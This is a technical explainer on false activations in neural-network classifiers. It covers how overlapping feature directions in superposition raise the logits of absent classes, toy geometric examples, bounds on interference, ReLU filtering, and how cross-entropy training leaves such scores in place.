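# False activations in classifiers: how interference between features raises the scores of the wrong classes

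## What is a false activation in a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one or more classes from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used to train and test classifiers, has ten classes, including car, truck, ship, cat and dog. The usual version of ImageNet, a much larger collection, has a thousand. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic steps (layers) with adjustable numbers (weights). Training tunes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on the training pictures. For each picture, the network computes a score for every class, including the many that are absent from the picture. A false activation is a positive contribution to the score of a class the picture does not belong to. If a photograph of a truck raises the score for "ship", that is a false activation, even when "truck"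 scores far higher and the final answer is right.

Researchers often ignore these lower scores. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) criticizes earlier work for looking mainly at the highest score, and treats all the scores as a response to features in the image. It also acknowledges that the scores of unrelated classes might be small random values that carry no information. Judging whether they are requires knowing how a classifier computes a score.

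### From picture to score

The truck photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Early layers respond to simple patterns and later layers to parts of objects. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the individual neurons of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number. They found curve and edge detectors in the early layers, and detectors for wheels and floppy ears in later ones. One neuron in a fairly late layer responds to cars. Its output rises when earlier neurons detect windows high in its field of view or wheels low in it.

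Wheels, windows and fur are features, that is, properties of the input that the network represents. The strength with which a feature is present is its activation. Just before the final layer, the network has reduced the picture to a list of m numbers, the representation h. The number m is the width. One can think of h as an arrow, or vector, in a space of m dimensions. A feature need not correspond to any single number in the list. On the usual account it has a direction of its own in the space, and the representation is roughly the sum of all these directions, each multiplied by its activation:

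h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Here v_j is the direction of feature j, a_j is its activation, and M is the number of features. Two photographs that differ mainly in how strongly wheels appear should have representations that differ mainly along the wheel direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, cite as evidence for it that changing a representation along such a direction changes the network's output, so the network computes with these directions. The hypothesis is an approximation, and the word "feature" is less precisely defined than the formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions and do not firmly commit to any.

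The final layer turns h into scores. For each class c it holds a class vector w_c, which is a list of m weights, and one extra number b_c, the bias. The raw score, or logit, is

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The dot product w_c · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the two arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (2021) describes the class vectors as prototypes, one per class, that the network compares with the representation.

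Suppose the width is 2 and the biases are zero. The class vectors are (1, 0) for "truck" and (0.25, 0.97) for "ship", which have nearly the same length but are not quite perpendicular. A truck photograph with the representation (4, 0) then gets a logit of 4 for "truck" and 1 for "ship". The representation is zero in the second dimension, so the "ship" logit comes entirely from the ship vector's small component in the direction of the truck vector.

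Anyone who has the model can check the class vectors for this overlap, since they are the rows of the final layer's weight matrix. Feature directions are harder to find because researchers have to estimate them, which introduces errors.

### From score to probability

Logits can be any size, so classifiers convert them to probabilities, usually with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

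The denominator of softmax sums over all classes, so the probabilities always add up to one. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) notes that softmax treats the classes as mutually exclusive. One class gets the highest probability even when the evidence for every class is weak, and any increase in one class's probability reduces the total left for the others.

The alternative is a separate sigmoid for each class:

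p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c))

Each class now gets its own yes-or-no judgement, and the formula for its probability doesn't include any other class. Several classes may have a high probability at once, or none may. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers this way so that a model could give several answers for one picture.

The toy example shows how differently the two functions treat the same stray score. The lower row of the table shows both logits after subtracting 3.

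| Logits (truck, ship) | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.73 |
| 1, −2 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.73, 0.12 |

Softmax gives the same result in both rows because it depends only on the differences between logits, so a false activation that raised every logit by the same amount would not affect it. The sigmoid scores differ between the rows, and in the upper row a classifier that accepts every class above 0.5 would report a ship as well as a truck.

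Softmax can also obscure the logits, because each class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) mapped which parts of an elephant photograph supported each of the three top-scoring classes, all of them kinds of elephant. The three maps looked much alike before softmax, since the same characteristics identify every kind. They differed after softmax, where the ears distinguished the classes. A class's probability may drop because the evidence for that class has weakened, or only because another class's logit has risen. It is therefore cleaner to define false activation on the logit.

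Some papers use a stricter definition. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025), whose classifier uses sigmoids, counts a class as "activated" only when its probability passes a threshold, by default 0.5. Many false activations stay well below that. For an ImageNet picture of a rock python, the SIDE classifier gave substantial probabilities to several similar snakes, while an older softmax model put nearly all the probability on one class. The two models also differ in their training and in the parts they recognise, so the comparison illustrates what softmax conceals but doesn't measure it.

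### Where the stray score comes from

A truck photograph can raise the score for "ship" by more than one route, and the routes call for different explanations.

One is overlap, a non-zero dot product between two directions. Wheels are not evidence of a ship, but if the wheel direction points slightly towards the class vector for "ship", visible wheels on a truck will raise the ship logit. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions, because a space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a widely used ImageNet classifier, reads 1,000 logits from a representation of 512 dimensions. Its class vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular.

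Unlike interference, a shared feature is real evidence for more than one class, as fur is for cat and dog. Large flat sides of painted metal might be such a feature for trucks and ships. Dubovik and colleagues found clear cases in a classifier for dog breeds, where one learned visual pattern, large pointy ears, counts towards Chihuahua, Basenji and Pembroke. The ears in a photograph of a Chihuahua therefore also raise the scores for the other two breeds. Adding more dimensions would not prevent this, because the ears would still count towards all three breeds.

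In a trained network, it is hard to tell whether two class vectors overlap because the network is short of dimensions or because the classes resemble each other. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" both contain a component along the fur direction, that alone gives them a positive dot product, however many dimensions the network has. Stevinson and colleagues saw this sort of pattern in classifiers for everyday photographs. The cat vector lay relatively close to the dog vector, and retraining from different random starting weights produced much the same arrangement. They attributed this to visual features that the classes share. Determining the cause of an overlap therefore requires examining the underlying features as well as the class vectors.

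The background of a picture can also cause false activations. Ships in photographs are usually on water, so a network can learn to treat water as evidence for "ship". A truck parked on a quay then gets a high "ship" score because of the harbour. *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020) considers such "non-essential information" a possible cause of errors, along with similarity between the classes. These associations come from the choice of training pictures and can arise even when all the directions are perpendicular. The rest of this report does not cover them.

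A positive score for "ship" is not a false activation if the picture shows a ship behind the truck, even when the dataset labels the picture only as "truck".

### Interference, superposition and polysemantic neurons

Interference is the change that one feature causes in the reading of another feature or class because their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues explain that when directions are only almost perpendicular, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference can raise or lower a reading. For example, if the wheel direction points partly away from the ship vector, wheels lower the score for "ship". A false activation caused by overlap is interference that raises the score of an absent class.

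*Class Interference of Deep Neural Networks* (Diao, Yao and Jiang, 2022) uses "interference" to mean the mutual confusion of similar classes, measured as the share of test pictures of one class that the network labels as another. On CIFAR-10, the worst pair is cat and dog. This measure includes only final answers, so it does not count a truck picture that raises the ship score but is still labelled "truck". Confusion may also have nothing to do with a crowded representation, since people also find it hard to tell cats from dogs at low resolution. From here on, "interference" has the geometric meaning, and "confusion" means mistaking one class for another.

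Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. It works because a space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions but, when m is large, for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. The features must also remain readable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for a chosen tolerance ε, a single decoder (a rule for reading the features back) recover at least a share 1 − ε of the variance of each feature.

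Their smallest example has two features and one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. If both are present, they cancel and h is zero, as it is when neither is present. The scheme is useful as long as the two features seldom occur together. Superposition of this kind makes overlap unavoidable, but overlap can also occur without it, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, which both have fur.

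A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, they generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Superposition would explain such a neuron well, since a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But a polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition, although people often treat the two as the same thing.

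Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, without any interference between the features. Shi and colleagues illustrate this by rotating an arrangement in which two features, cat faces and car fronts, are each stored on their own neuron. After a rotation of 45 degrees, a cat face of strength 1 produces the outputs (0.71, 0.71) and a car front produces (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so reading a car front along the cat-face direction gives 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference, and rotating back would return each to its own neuron with nothing lost.

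Olah and colleagues did find stronger evidence than a mixed neuron. In the layer after InceptionV1's car neuron, they found no equally clean car neuron. The car feature was instead spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called superposition. They explained that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. This is plausible, but it rests on tracing one feature through two layers. They did not count the features in the later layer or measure the angles between the features' directions, as the definition requires.

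False activations depend on the angles between feature directions and class vectors, not on which neurons carry the features. The final layer computes each logit from the dot product of the representation and a class vector, so rotating the representation and the class vectors together leaves every logit unchanged. A network full of polysemantic neurons can therefore have no false activations. They can still occur when each neuron responds to only one feature. For example, if the class vector for "ship" puts positive weight on the neuron for wheels, every truck will get a higher "ship" score.

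## How does evidence for one class reach the score of another?

The representation of a truck photograph is a sum of feature directions, so each logit that the final layer computes from it is a sum as well. Putting h ≈ a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M into the formula z_c = w_c · h + b_c gives

z_c ≈ a₁(w_c · v₁) + a₂(w_c · v₂) + … + a_M(w_c · v_M) + b_c

Each feature adds to a class's logit its activation multiplied by the class's sensitivity to it, which is the dot product of the feature's direction with the class vector. Training fixes the sensitivities, so only the activations change from picture to picture. An inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its overlap with the class vector. The bias adds the same amount for every picture, so it can make one class's logit generally higher than another's, but it can't raise the "ship" logit in response to a truck.

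The sum splits into the class's own evidence and the contributions of everything else. If the picture shows a ship, the hull and masts are the class's own evidence, and any wheels on the quay belong to the rest. If it shows only a truck, there is no evidence for "ship", and every positive term that the truck's features add to the ship logit is a false activation. Shi and colleagues split any linear readout the same way, into signal and "cross-talk", and add a third term for the part of the representation that the listed features don't capture. Researchers only partly know the features of a trained network, so some of the false activation they measure may belong to that third term.

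### Overlap and shared features in the same sum

A sensitivity w_c · v_j can mix evidence from a shared feature with the effect of overlap. To separate the two, write the class vector itself as a weighted sum of feature directions, w_c = β₁v₁ + … + β_M v_M, where every direction has length 1. The sensitivity to feature j is then

w_c · v_j = β_j + Σ_{i≠j} β_i (v_i · v_j)

The number β_j is the weight the class gives to feature j itself. A shared feature has a positive weight in several classes. The remaining terms come from the class's weights on other features, and they are zero if those features are perpendicular to feature j.

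Suppose the ship vector weights hulls at 1 and painted metal sides at 0.4. The truck photograph has metal sides at strength 2, wheels at strength 3 and no hull. The hull direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the wheel direction and −0.05 with the metal direction, while wheels and metal are perpendicular. The metal sides then add 2 × (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.7 to the ship logit, and the wheels add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The shared feature accounts for 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of this total, and overlap between directions accounts for the other 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.2. A wider network with perpendicular feature directions would remove only the 0.2.

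When a trained network has more directions than dimensions, the weights β are not unique. Infinitely many weighted sums of those directions produce the same vector, as Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. An analyst who has found the wheel direction can measure how strongly "ship" responds to it, but how much of that response is shared evidence and how much is overlap depends on which features the analyst assumes make up the ship vector.

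Two features can overlap without one raising the score of the other's class, because the class vector can be orthogonal to the unwanted feature. For example, suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The class vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. But when there are more features than dimensions, no set of class vectors can detect every feature without some interference.

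### Five classes in a plane

For example, a classifier might have five classes and a width of two. Each class has one feature, and its class vector and feature direction are the same vector of length 1. The five vectors are spaced 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a regular pentagon, and all biases are zero. Elhage and colleagues found this pentagon in small networks they trained to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs.

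The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbouring arrows and −0.81 for arrows two steps apart. The table gives the logits for three pictures.

| Active classes and strengths | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 5 | 5 | 1.55 | −4.05 | −4.05 | 1.55 |
| 2 and 5 at strength 3 each | 1.85 | 0.57 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.57 |
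| 1 and 2 at strength 3 each | 3.93 | 3.93 | −1.50 | −4.85 | −1.50 |

With class 1 alone, the classifier gets the answer right by a wide margin, but classes 2 and 5 still each receive a false activation of 5 × 0.31 = 1.55.

When classes 2 and 5 are both active, class 1 gets the highest logit although the picture contains nothing from class 1. Each active class adds 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 to class 1's logit, for a total of 1.85 when calculated from unrounded values. Classes 2 and 5 also lower each other's logits because their arrows are two steps apart. Class 2 gets 3 from its own feature and loses 2.43 to class 5, which leaves 0.57.

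A better final layer could not correct this error. The two arrows of length 3 largely cancel, and their sum is an arrow of length 1.85 that points exactly along class 1. A faint example of class 1 alone, at strength 1.85, has the same representation, so the information that would distinguish the two pictures is lost before the final layer. The earlier scheme h = f₁ − f₂ loses information in the same way when both features are present.

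Allowing class vectors to differ from feature directions doesn't help either. For five independent features of equal variance in two dimensions, Shi and colleagues calculate that reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least 7.5, and that the best linear readout lowers it to 3. The pentagon attains both values. But its best readout is the original arrows multiplied by 0.4, so all five scores shrink in the same proportion and class 1 still has the highest score.

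The last line of the table shows a case where overlap helps. Classes 1 and 2 are neighbours, so when they appear together, each adds 0.93 to the other's logit, which is called constructive interference. Whether the overlap of two classes helps or harms therefore depends on how often they appear together as well as on the angle between them.

### One active feature or several

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of neurons in language models, names two kinds of interference, both of which occur in the pentagon. In alternating interference, one feature is present and another is absent, and the network has to recognise the absent one as absent. An example is the 1.55 that class 1 adds to class 2's score. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and each distorts the reading of the other, as when class 5 lowers class 2's score from 3 to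 0.57.

Simultaneous interference, where both features are on, is harder to correct than alternating interference, where only one is. Suppose features A and B are each either off or on at strength 1, and overlap by 0.3. The reading along A's direction is 0.3 when only B is on, 1 when only A is on, and 1.3 when both are. A later layer can correct alternating interference with any threshold between 0.3 and 1. To correct simultaneous interference, it must also map 1 and 1.3 to the same output, while keeping that output distinct from the one for 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues consider this much harder for the functions that networks apply to such readings.

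They add that interference affects features with a continuous range of strengths more than features that are either on or off. In the pentagon, a reading of 1.55 for class 2 could mean a weak class 2 or a strong class 1. A threshold on that reading alone cannot separate the two cases, so one has to look at the other logits.

Simultaneous interference is also much rarer if features are sparse. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of alternating interference between two features is roughly proportional to p, and the chance of simultaneous interference is roughly proportional to p². Nanda calculates this for two features that point in opposite directions and are each present 1% of the time. Storing both features helps the network on about 2% of inputs, and the network fails on the 0.01% where both are present.

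Simultaneous interference can occur even in a dataset with one label per picture, because a single object can activate several features at once. A truck activates the features for wheels, windows and metal sides, and their leaks can combine in the logit of one absent class, as the leaks from classes 2 and 5 did in class 1.

### Why negative overlap does less harm

When only one class is active, negative overlap lowers only the logits of absent classes. The −4.05 for classes 3 and 4 increases the correct class's margin over them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore uses the term "harmful interference" only for positive overlap, where a more positive dot product between two feature directions makes a spurious activation more likely. Negative overlap becomes harmful when both features are present, because it then lowers the scores of correct classes.

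Crowding forces class vectors to overlap, but the overlap doesn't always have to be positive. Two classes can point in opposite directions along one axis, the next two along a perpendicular axis, and so on. This fits up to 2m classes into m dimensions without any positive overlap. The thousand ImageNet classes would need 500 axes, and ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so its class vectors could in principle avoid positive overlap with one another entirely. Beyond 2m classes, some positive overlap is unavoidable. In a plane, for example, this happens with the fifth vector. The same limit applies to features, which may far outnumber classes.

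### How large the leaks are in high dimensions

Two directions in a space of several hundred dimensions usually interfere much less than the arrows of the pentagon. If we choose two arrows of length 1 at random and rotate the space so that the first lies along an axis, their dot product is the second arrow's coordinate on that axis. In m dimensions, the squares of the second arrow's coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/m and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√m, with either sign equally likely. For 512 dimensions, that size is about 0.044.

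One active feature of strength a therefore changes the logit of an unrelated class by about a/√m. If k features of that strength are active, some of their leaks are positive and some negative, and they partly cancel. Their sum grows with the square root of k:

typical leak ≈ a √(k/m)

Ten features of strength 5 in 512 dimensions typically leak a total of about 0.7 into an unrelated class, while one feature of strength 5 that lies along a class vector contributes 5 to that class. But a classifier with 1,000 classes computes 999 logits for absent classes, and the largest of these is the most likely to exceed the correct class's logit. If the leaks follow a bell curve, the largest is a little over three times the typical size, or about 2.3.

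Careful arrangement can do somewhat better than chance, and a theorem known as the Welch bound says how much better. For K arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, with K larger than m, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((K − m) / (m(K − 1)))

Shi and colleagues sketch the proof. The dot products of all the arrows with one another form a K × K matrix. Its diagonal contains K ones, so its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, add up to K. At most m of them are non-zero, so the sum of their squares is at least K²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. Subtracting the K ones on the diagonal leaves at least K(K − m)/m for the K(K − 1) overlaps between different arrows. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (K − m)/(m(K − 1)), and the largest squared overlap must be at least as large.

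For 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.031, compared with 0.044 for random directions. Both figures describe the typical size of an overlap, because the proof bounds the average, so the best possible arrangement reduces typical interference by about 30%. It reduces the largest overlap by more, because the largest among the nearly 500,000 pairs of 1,000 random directions would be around 0.2.

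Careful arrangement loses its advantage over chance as the number of vectors grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that the bound on the largest overlap approaches 1/√m when vectors far outnumber the m dimensions. For 50,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, it is 0.044. A set reaches the bound only if all its overlaps are equally large, which is possible for at most about m²/2 vectors, or roughly 131,000 in 512 dimensions. In larger sets, some vectors must overlap more. Smaller sets can also miss the bound. For the pentagon, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81. In that paper's trained models, the mean squared overlap between vectors of nearly unit length closely matched the theoretical minimum.

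The square-root rule gives the typical leak, but the leak in a particular picture can be larger. If all k leaks into a class are positive, they can add up to as much as k times the largest overlap. With ten active features of equal strength, a width of 1,000 keeps the typical leak at a tenth of one feature's strength. Shi and colleagues show that guaranteeing this limit for every combination of ten features, by keeping all pairwise overlaps small, requires a width of the order of k²/ε², where ε is the permitted leak as a share of one feature's strength. Here that is about 10,000 dimensions.

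Shi and colleagues also report a theorem by Garg and others that any fixed linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of k to recover all such combinations. Procedures that search for the sparsest set of features consistent with each representation need a width roughly proportional to k. The final layer of a classifier is a fixed linear readout and cannot search. Its task is easier, though, because it only has to give the correct class the highest score, not recover the strength of every feature.

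### Related classes

These estimates assume that directions are random relative to one another, that features activate independently, and that class vectors have length 1. Related classes are a more serious problem than unequal lengths, which are easy to correct for because doubling a class vector's length doubles both the class's own evidence and every leak into it.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because features are related. For example, the days of the week may share a few dimensions so that the model can represent their order. In one of the paper's examples, the features of a hand game interfere with one another, and so do coin features, but the two groups are perpendicular. An average over all pairs would be misleading for such a network. Suppose the features for 20 kinds of snake overlap with each other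 by 0.3 and with nothing else. One snake feature active at strength 5 then adds 1.5 to the score of each of the other 19 snakes, compared with 0.22 under the random estimate, and adds nothing to the score of "truck".

Leaks from related features tend to raise the scores of the same classes, so their total grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, rather than √k, as it would if their signs were random. Ten features of strength 5 that each overlap with a class by +0.044 raise its logit by 2.2, about three times the 0.7 typical of random signs.

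In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million chunks of text, and trained a network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each word is a feature, so the features and their directions are known exactly. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle that reflected which months tend to occur together, and seasonal words lined up with the matching months. "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas". If a text mentions all the months, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out.

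The reading of a feature in this network, before its final filtering step, has the familiar form:

reading of feature i = ‖v_i‖² a_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · v_j) a_j + b_i

If the direction v_i has a squared length of only 0.3, it recovers 30% of the feature's activation. Prieto and colleagues show that interference supplies exactly the missing 70% in an idealised linear model, when the data is correlated enough to vary in no more independent directions than the network has dimensions. The random estimate would treat that contribution as noise around zero. But when a text about December never mentions Christmas, "December" still raises the reading for "Christmas", and something else in the network must bring it back to zero.

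Elhage and colleagues found a related pattern in their small networks. Features that tend to occur together end up perpendicular if there is room and close together if there isn't, whereas features that seldom occur together tend to overlap negatively. The random estimate of 1/√m is still a useful baseline for unrelated features, such as those of trucks and snakes. An overlap well above it is a reason to look for a relation between the classes.

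### Filtering by bias and ReLU

The layers before the representation can remove small leaks. A neuron there typically computes a weighted sum, adds a bias, and applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

output = ReLU(signal + interference + b)

ReLU sets negative interference on an inactive feature to zero. Elhage and colleagues observe that negative overlap therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active. A negative bias also removes small positive interference by pushing it below zero before ReLU is applied.

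This method can remove the pentagon's interference perfectly, at least for a single feature at full strength. If activations run from 0 to 1, each arrow is lengthened to 1.2 and every bias is −0.45, a feature at strength 1 produces an output of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 for itself and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for each neighbour. The trained pentagons of Elhage and colleagues similarly have slightly negative biases and arrow lengths changed to compensate.

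The filter also weakens real signals. A feature at half strength comes out at 0.28, and one weaker than 0.31 comes out at zero. The filter can fail completely when two features are active. If features 2 and 5 are both at full strength, the output for the absent feature 1 is 0.45, while the outputs for features 2 and 5 are zero.

Many weak leaks can have the same effect as two strong ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, stress that negative biases suppress spurious activations only while the total interference stays bounded. A bias of −0.2 blocks a single leak of 0.044, but ten such leaks with the same sign add up to 0.44, which is enough to overcome the bias.

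There is some evidence that large networks filter in this way. Gurnee and colleagues examined seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose neurons use a smoother relative of ReLU. They reasoned that neurons which pick features out of superposition should combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, and found this combination mainly in the early layers. This evidence is indirect, since weights and biases could take such values for other reasons. More directly, they found three neurons that respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the three share few of these phrases. The sum of their outputs therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. Spreading a feature over several neurons is thus another way to distinguish it from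 interference.

A classifier's logits go straight into softmax or the sigmoids, without a ReLU to filter out interference. The bias b_c cannot replace this filter, because it lowers the logit of "ship" by the same amount whether the picture shows a ship or a truck. Softmax makes low scores small relative to the highest one, but never exactly zero. Filtering in earlier layers cannot prevent interference that arises in the final layer.

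## Why does training leave these activations in place?

Training adjusts both the class vectors and the layers before them, so it could in principle remove false activations. But a network can often reach a lower loss by keeping more features with some interference than by dropping features to avoid it. Most classifiers also use a loss that hardly changes once an absent class has a low predicted probability, whatever its raw score. And if a classifier has at least two more classes than dimensions, its class vectors cannot all point away from one another.

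### The trade between capacity and interference

The capacity argument in its present form comes from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, the source of the pentagon described earlier. Each network receives a list x of n feature activations, compresses it to m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs the list from them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction W_i of feature i, so the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between features. In the basic experiments the features are independent. Each is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

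L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, because storing another feature would add more error through interference than it removed. With the ReLU, the network does the same as long as every feature is always active. As sparsity rises, it starts to store extra features in shared dimensions. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features started sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last. The sharing features were initially arranged in opposed pairs, with one direction the exact negative of the other, and moved to more crowded shapes as the data became sparser.

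The reason is that sparse inputs rarely contain two active features, so inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. If only feature i is active, the error is

I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU((W_j · W_i) x_i + b_j)²

The first term measures how badly the network reconstructs the feature that is present. The second measures the false readings of absent features that remain after the ReLU removes the negative ones. Storing one more feature therefore lowers the first term and raises the second only slightly.

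Shi and colleagues compare the error from storing one feature with the error from storing two as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is present with probability p. A network that stores only f₁ and always reports f₂ as absent has an expected squared error of p. One that stores both fails only when both are present, and then misses both, so its error is 2p². Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below one half. This threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, the weighted error is 0.1p for ignoring it and 1.1p² for storing both, so storing both is better only when p is below about 9%.

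Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances. The best solution changed abruptly from ignoring the second feature to storing it opposite the first. They then trained larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what share of a dimension each feature occupied:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1, and one that the network does not represent has D_i = 0. The values in between clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

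| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some positive |

Different shapes occupied perpendicular parts of the space, so features interfered only within their own group. Opposed pairs were the most persistent arrangement, appearing over a wide range of sparsities. In the pentagon, a positive overlap of 0.31 remains after training because any arrangement without it would represent fewer features.

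### What later work revised

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of their model, and considered it much less likely to carry over to real networks than superposition itself. Work on other models supports that caution. Shi and colleagues describe a version by Scherlis and others with a quadratic objective, which tends to produce one large group of overlapping features instead of the small polygons found in the ReLU network. In that model, important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones get none, and those in between may share. Sharing is beneficial only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, extreme values dominate, is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Sparse features usually have a kurtosis well above 3. For example, a feature that is either on or off, and on for 5% of inputs, has a kurtosis of about 18.

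Correlation between features, as well as sparsity, can lead a network to share dimensions among them, because features that vary together can partly reconstruct one another. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of ReLU network on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle, as a network without a ReLU does. With six to ten, it switched to opposed pairs, and with twelve it made all the directions perpendicular. Filtering out interference requires directions of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. When correlated features reconstruct one another instead, the squared weights need to add up to only the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours this second solution.

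Unlike all these networks, a classifier's final layer has no ReLU after the scores and no loss that requires it to reconstruct every feature. One experiment shows that sharing does not depend on either. Stevinson and colleagues trained purely linear networks to identify which class had the most evidence in a list of numbers, with as many as 90 classes represented in 30 dimensions. The networks were more than 95% accurate, although their class vectors had to overlap. Under a squared-error loss with independent features, the best linear network would have ignored 60 of the 90. Stevinson and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which depends on the scores differently.

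### Cross-entropy and unlikely classes

For a picture whose true class is t, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to t:

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

To see how training changes a logit z_c, differentiate both terms. The first contributes −1 if c is the true class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_c. So

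∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Training moves in the opposite direction to this gradient. On a truck photograph, it pushes the truck logit up with a force of 1 − p_truck and the ship logit down with a force of p_ship. If the classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.0001, the downward force is only 0.0001.

That can happen while the ship logit is well above zero. Suppose the truck logit is 12, the ship logit is 2.8, and all other logits are far lower. The gap of 9.2 gives "ship" a probability of about 0.0001. Logits of 9.2 and 0 would give the same probability and the same force, because the loss depends only on the differences between logits. The forces on all the logits also add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one, so training on a picture exerts no force on the average logit. Minimising cross-entropy widens the margin between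 the correct class and the others, but it does not push the wrong classes' scores towards zero. A squared-error loss with a target of zero would push the same ship logit down with a force of 2 × 2.8 = 5.6.

The gradient for a class vector w_c is the gradient for its logit multiplied by the representation, or (p_c − y_c)h. The truck photograph therefore moves the ship vector away from the photograph's representation with a weight of 0.0001. A ship photograph classified correctly with probability 0.9 moves the ship vector towards that photograph's representation with a weight of 0.1, which is a thousand times as large. If both photographs show painted metal at the same strength, it would take about a thousand such truck photographs to cancel the ship photograph's effect on the ship vector's sensitivity to metal.

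Longer training reduces the wrong class's probability, but more and more slowly. In a simple case with two classes and logits that training can move freely, the gap g between them grows at a rate of about 2exp(−g), so the wrong class's probability falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reaching 0.01% therefore takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 1%. Real networks will not follow this schedule exactly, because each change to the weights affects many pictures at once.

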